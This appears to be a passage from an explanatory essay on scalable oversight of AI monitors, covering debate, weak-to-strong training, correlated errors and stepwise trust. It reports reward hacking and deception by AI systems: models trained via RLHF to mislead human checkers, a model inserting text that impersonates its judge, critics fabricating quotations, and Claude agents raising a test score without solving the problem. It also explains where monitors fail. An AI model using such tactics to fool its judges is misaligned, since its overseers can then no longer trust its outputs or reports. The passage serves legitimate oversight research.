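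Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. In three-member panels of identical models, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In seven-member panels of different models, minorities with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than minorities with the right answer.

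Jain and colleagues tested a short form of debate in which people saw two opposing AI arguments about a difficult sentence. These people did no better than without help, and significantly worse than people who saw only the evidence.

Style can also sway human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such devices is probably smaller. But training a model to win debates would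 also select for devices that sway judges.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models cooperate to reduce a dispute to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. For the two files, the point would be whether the order numbers match. Even the forecasting model might allow a simple check, because the monitor could extract ten customers' records from it while the officer watched. Such a demonstration can prove that the model leaks records. But if the monitor fails to extract any, someone else might still succeed, so demonstrations are better at confirming violations than compliance.

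### What happens when a model trains against its judge?

A judge who is reliable on ordinary answers may be unreliable on answers from a model trained to win the judge's approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with rewards based on human preferences, then gave people three to ten minutes to check the models' answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

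Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind with a model that solved maths problems and a weaker model that judged its solutions. Only the researchers had the answer key. As training went on, the judge gave higher rewards while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned tricks such as inserting text that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, it did this in almost every solution.

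The researchers then added a critic that earned rewards by convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. The judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the rewards came from the answer key. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This is valuable because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

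The critic could exploit the judge too. When its critiques had no word limit, they grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic fabricated quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first model reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

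*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) examined which AI judges are easiest to fool by training small models on school maths problems, with rewards from judges that did not see the correct answers. In one setting, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. Even this judge accepted a solution from a larger model that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

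Better judges were generally fooled less. Kenton and colleagues say the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang's experiments can't show whether this gap matters apart from the judge's own ability, because almost all of the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger advantage made judges harder to fool.

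A company that rewards a monitor for decisions and explanations its experts approve may make the monitor more persuasive without making it more accurate. If the approval rate rises from 80% to 95%, the company can check whether accuracy also rose on cases with known answers, but not on cases that only the monitor understands. Testing with a separate group of experts would help only if they aren't persuaded by the same things.

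### Training a strong model on weak labels

Instead of improving the judges, a company could try to train a monitor that is more accurate than the labels it learns from. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied this idea with a weak model in place of the human experts. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure in three steps. Researchers first train a small model on true labels, which makes it the weak supervisor. They then train a large model on the supervisor's labels, including its mistakes. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could have done. The share of the performance gap recovered is

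PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

Suppose the company's experts are right 80% of the time. A monitor trained on their labels is right 88% of the time, and the same monitor trained on true labels would be right 92% of the time. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then (88 − 80) / (92 − 80), or about 0.67. A PGR of 0 means that the monitor is no more accurate than the experts, and 1 means that the experts' mistakes did not reduce its accuracy.

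The strong model can do better than its labels if it already has the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly show which task to perform. It can also average out random errors in the labels, as Goldberg's model of clinical judges did. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that increased the model's confidence in its own predictions, to make it less likely to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

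Errors that reviewers share are harder to overcome. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses the problem mathematically and finds that when the weak labels are biased, standard methods generally don't lead to the right answer, even with unlimited data. If the reviewers who supply the labels learned from the old handbook, the monitor may learn to apply the old handbook too.

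Weak-to-strong training also works less well when conditions differ from those in training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image-recognition models on 19 kinds of corrupted images. On 11 of them, the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was negative. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the weak and strong models were closer in size. Both results are a concern for a monitor that is much more capable than its experts and faces cases unlike those they labelled.

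In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic asked AI agents to find better training methods. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of predicting which chatbot response people prefer. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, and their best method also worked on maths and programming. But when the team tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

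The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR, which the researchers calculated from the true labels. The agents used this feedback to choose between methods, and sometimes to find ways of raising the score without solving the problem. A company whose experts can't label the cases has no such score, so it can't tell a method with a PGR of 0.97 from one with a PGR of 0.23.

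### When the assistant shares the monitor's errors

Each of these methods uses one AI to help check another, which is circular. Suppose the monitor makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and experts can find those mistakes only with an assistant's help. If the assistant shares none of the monitor's errors and detects 80% of them, the experts find 40. If it shares 30 of the errors and detects 80% of the other 20, the experts find only 16. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but it looks better in the second because the assistant misses more of its mistakes.

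Models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues tested ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller open models two styles of prompt. Together, the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, including when all ten agreed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, with more shared errors between models from the same developer.

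A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions from written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. All the models may have read the criteria too literally. Or the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the "errors" may have been correct readings of the text.

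One response is to choose an assistant as unlike the monitor as possible. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models share few errors with small open models. But Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. A small model may therefore be unable to find the monitor's errors even if it doesn't share them, and the most capable assistants are the most likely to share them.

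The company can also plant decisions it knows to be wrong among those the experts review. If the experts find 80% of the planted mistakes and 16 real ones, the company would estimate that there are 16 / 0.8 = 20 real mistakes. In the second case above, there are actually 50. The estimate would be right only if errors that the assistant shares were as common among the planted mistakes as among the real ones, in which case the experts would find 32% of the planted mistakes. But the company can't plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

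Planting test cases works best when the hard part is finding them. A program can hide two matching files among 200,000 actions and record where they are, even though no expert could find them unaided. Planting a mistake about a technical question that nobody at the company understands is much harder, because someone has to know that it is a mistake.

Opposing advocates are rewarded for finding each other's errors. This helps when a model is able to detect an error but would otherwise pass over it, but not when neither advocate is able to recognize that the two files can be matched. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, both advocates were copies of the same model, so they probably had many of the same blind spots. Using different models would reduce this overlap, but the results on shared errors suggest that some would remain.

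### Can trust extend from one step to the next?

Supporters of a stepwise approach argue that experts can move gradually from cases they can check to cases they can't. They could first test an assistant on logs of 1,000 actions, which they can still read. If it works, they could use it to check a monitor on logs of 10,000 actions, then use that monitor to help check the next one on even longer logs. Each monitor would be only slightly more capable than the system checking it. If a method has worked for several groups of judges and several kinds of cases, there is no obvious reason it should fail just as the monitor overtakes the best human expert.

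Critics reply that nobody has tested this last step. A method can succeed on checkable cases because people notice and correct its mistakes, but they can't do that once they can no longer judge the results. Training may also favour decisions that look good to the judges over decisions that are good, and the judges would be least likely to notice the difference where they understand least. Small risks can also add up. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of preserving the monitor's reliability, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

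There is some evidence for this concern. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system grew stronger. Practical experience can't settle the question yet, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols for scalable oversight in production.

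The stepwise argument is strongest when decisions are hard to judge because the logs are long. The company can plant violations in logs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 actions, predict from the first two how many the monitor will miss in the third, and check the prediction. When the difficulty is technical, the company could pay a team of outside specialists to spend a month on 20 randomly chosen decisions that its own experts can't follow. If the monitor does as well on these as on easier cases, the company has evidence that the monitor's accuracy extends to decisions its experts can't follow. If no specialists could settle those decisions, the company would have to assume that the monitor makes similar errors on them to those it makes on decisions people can check.
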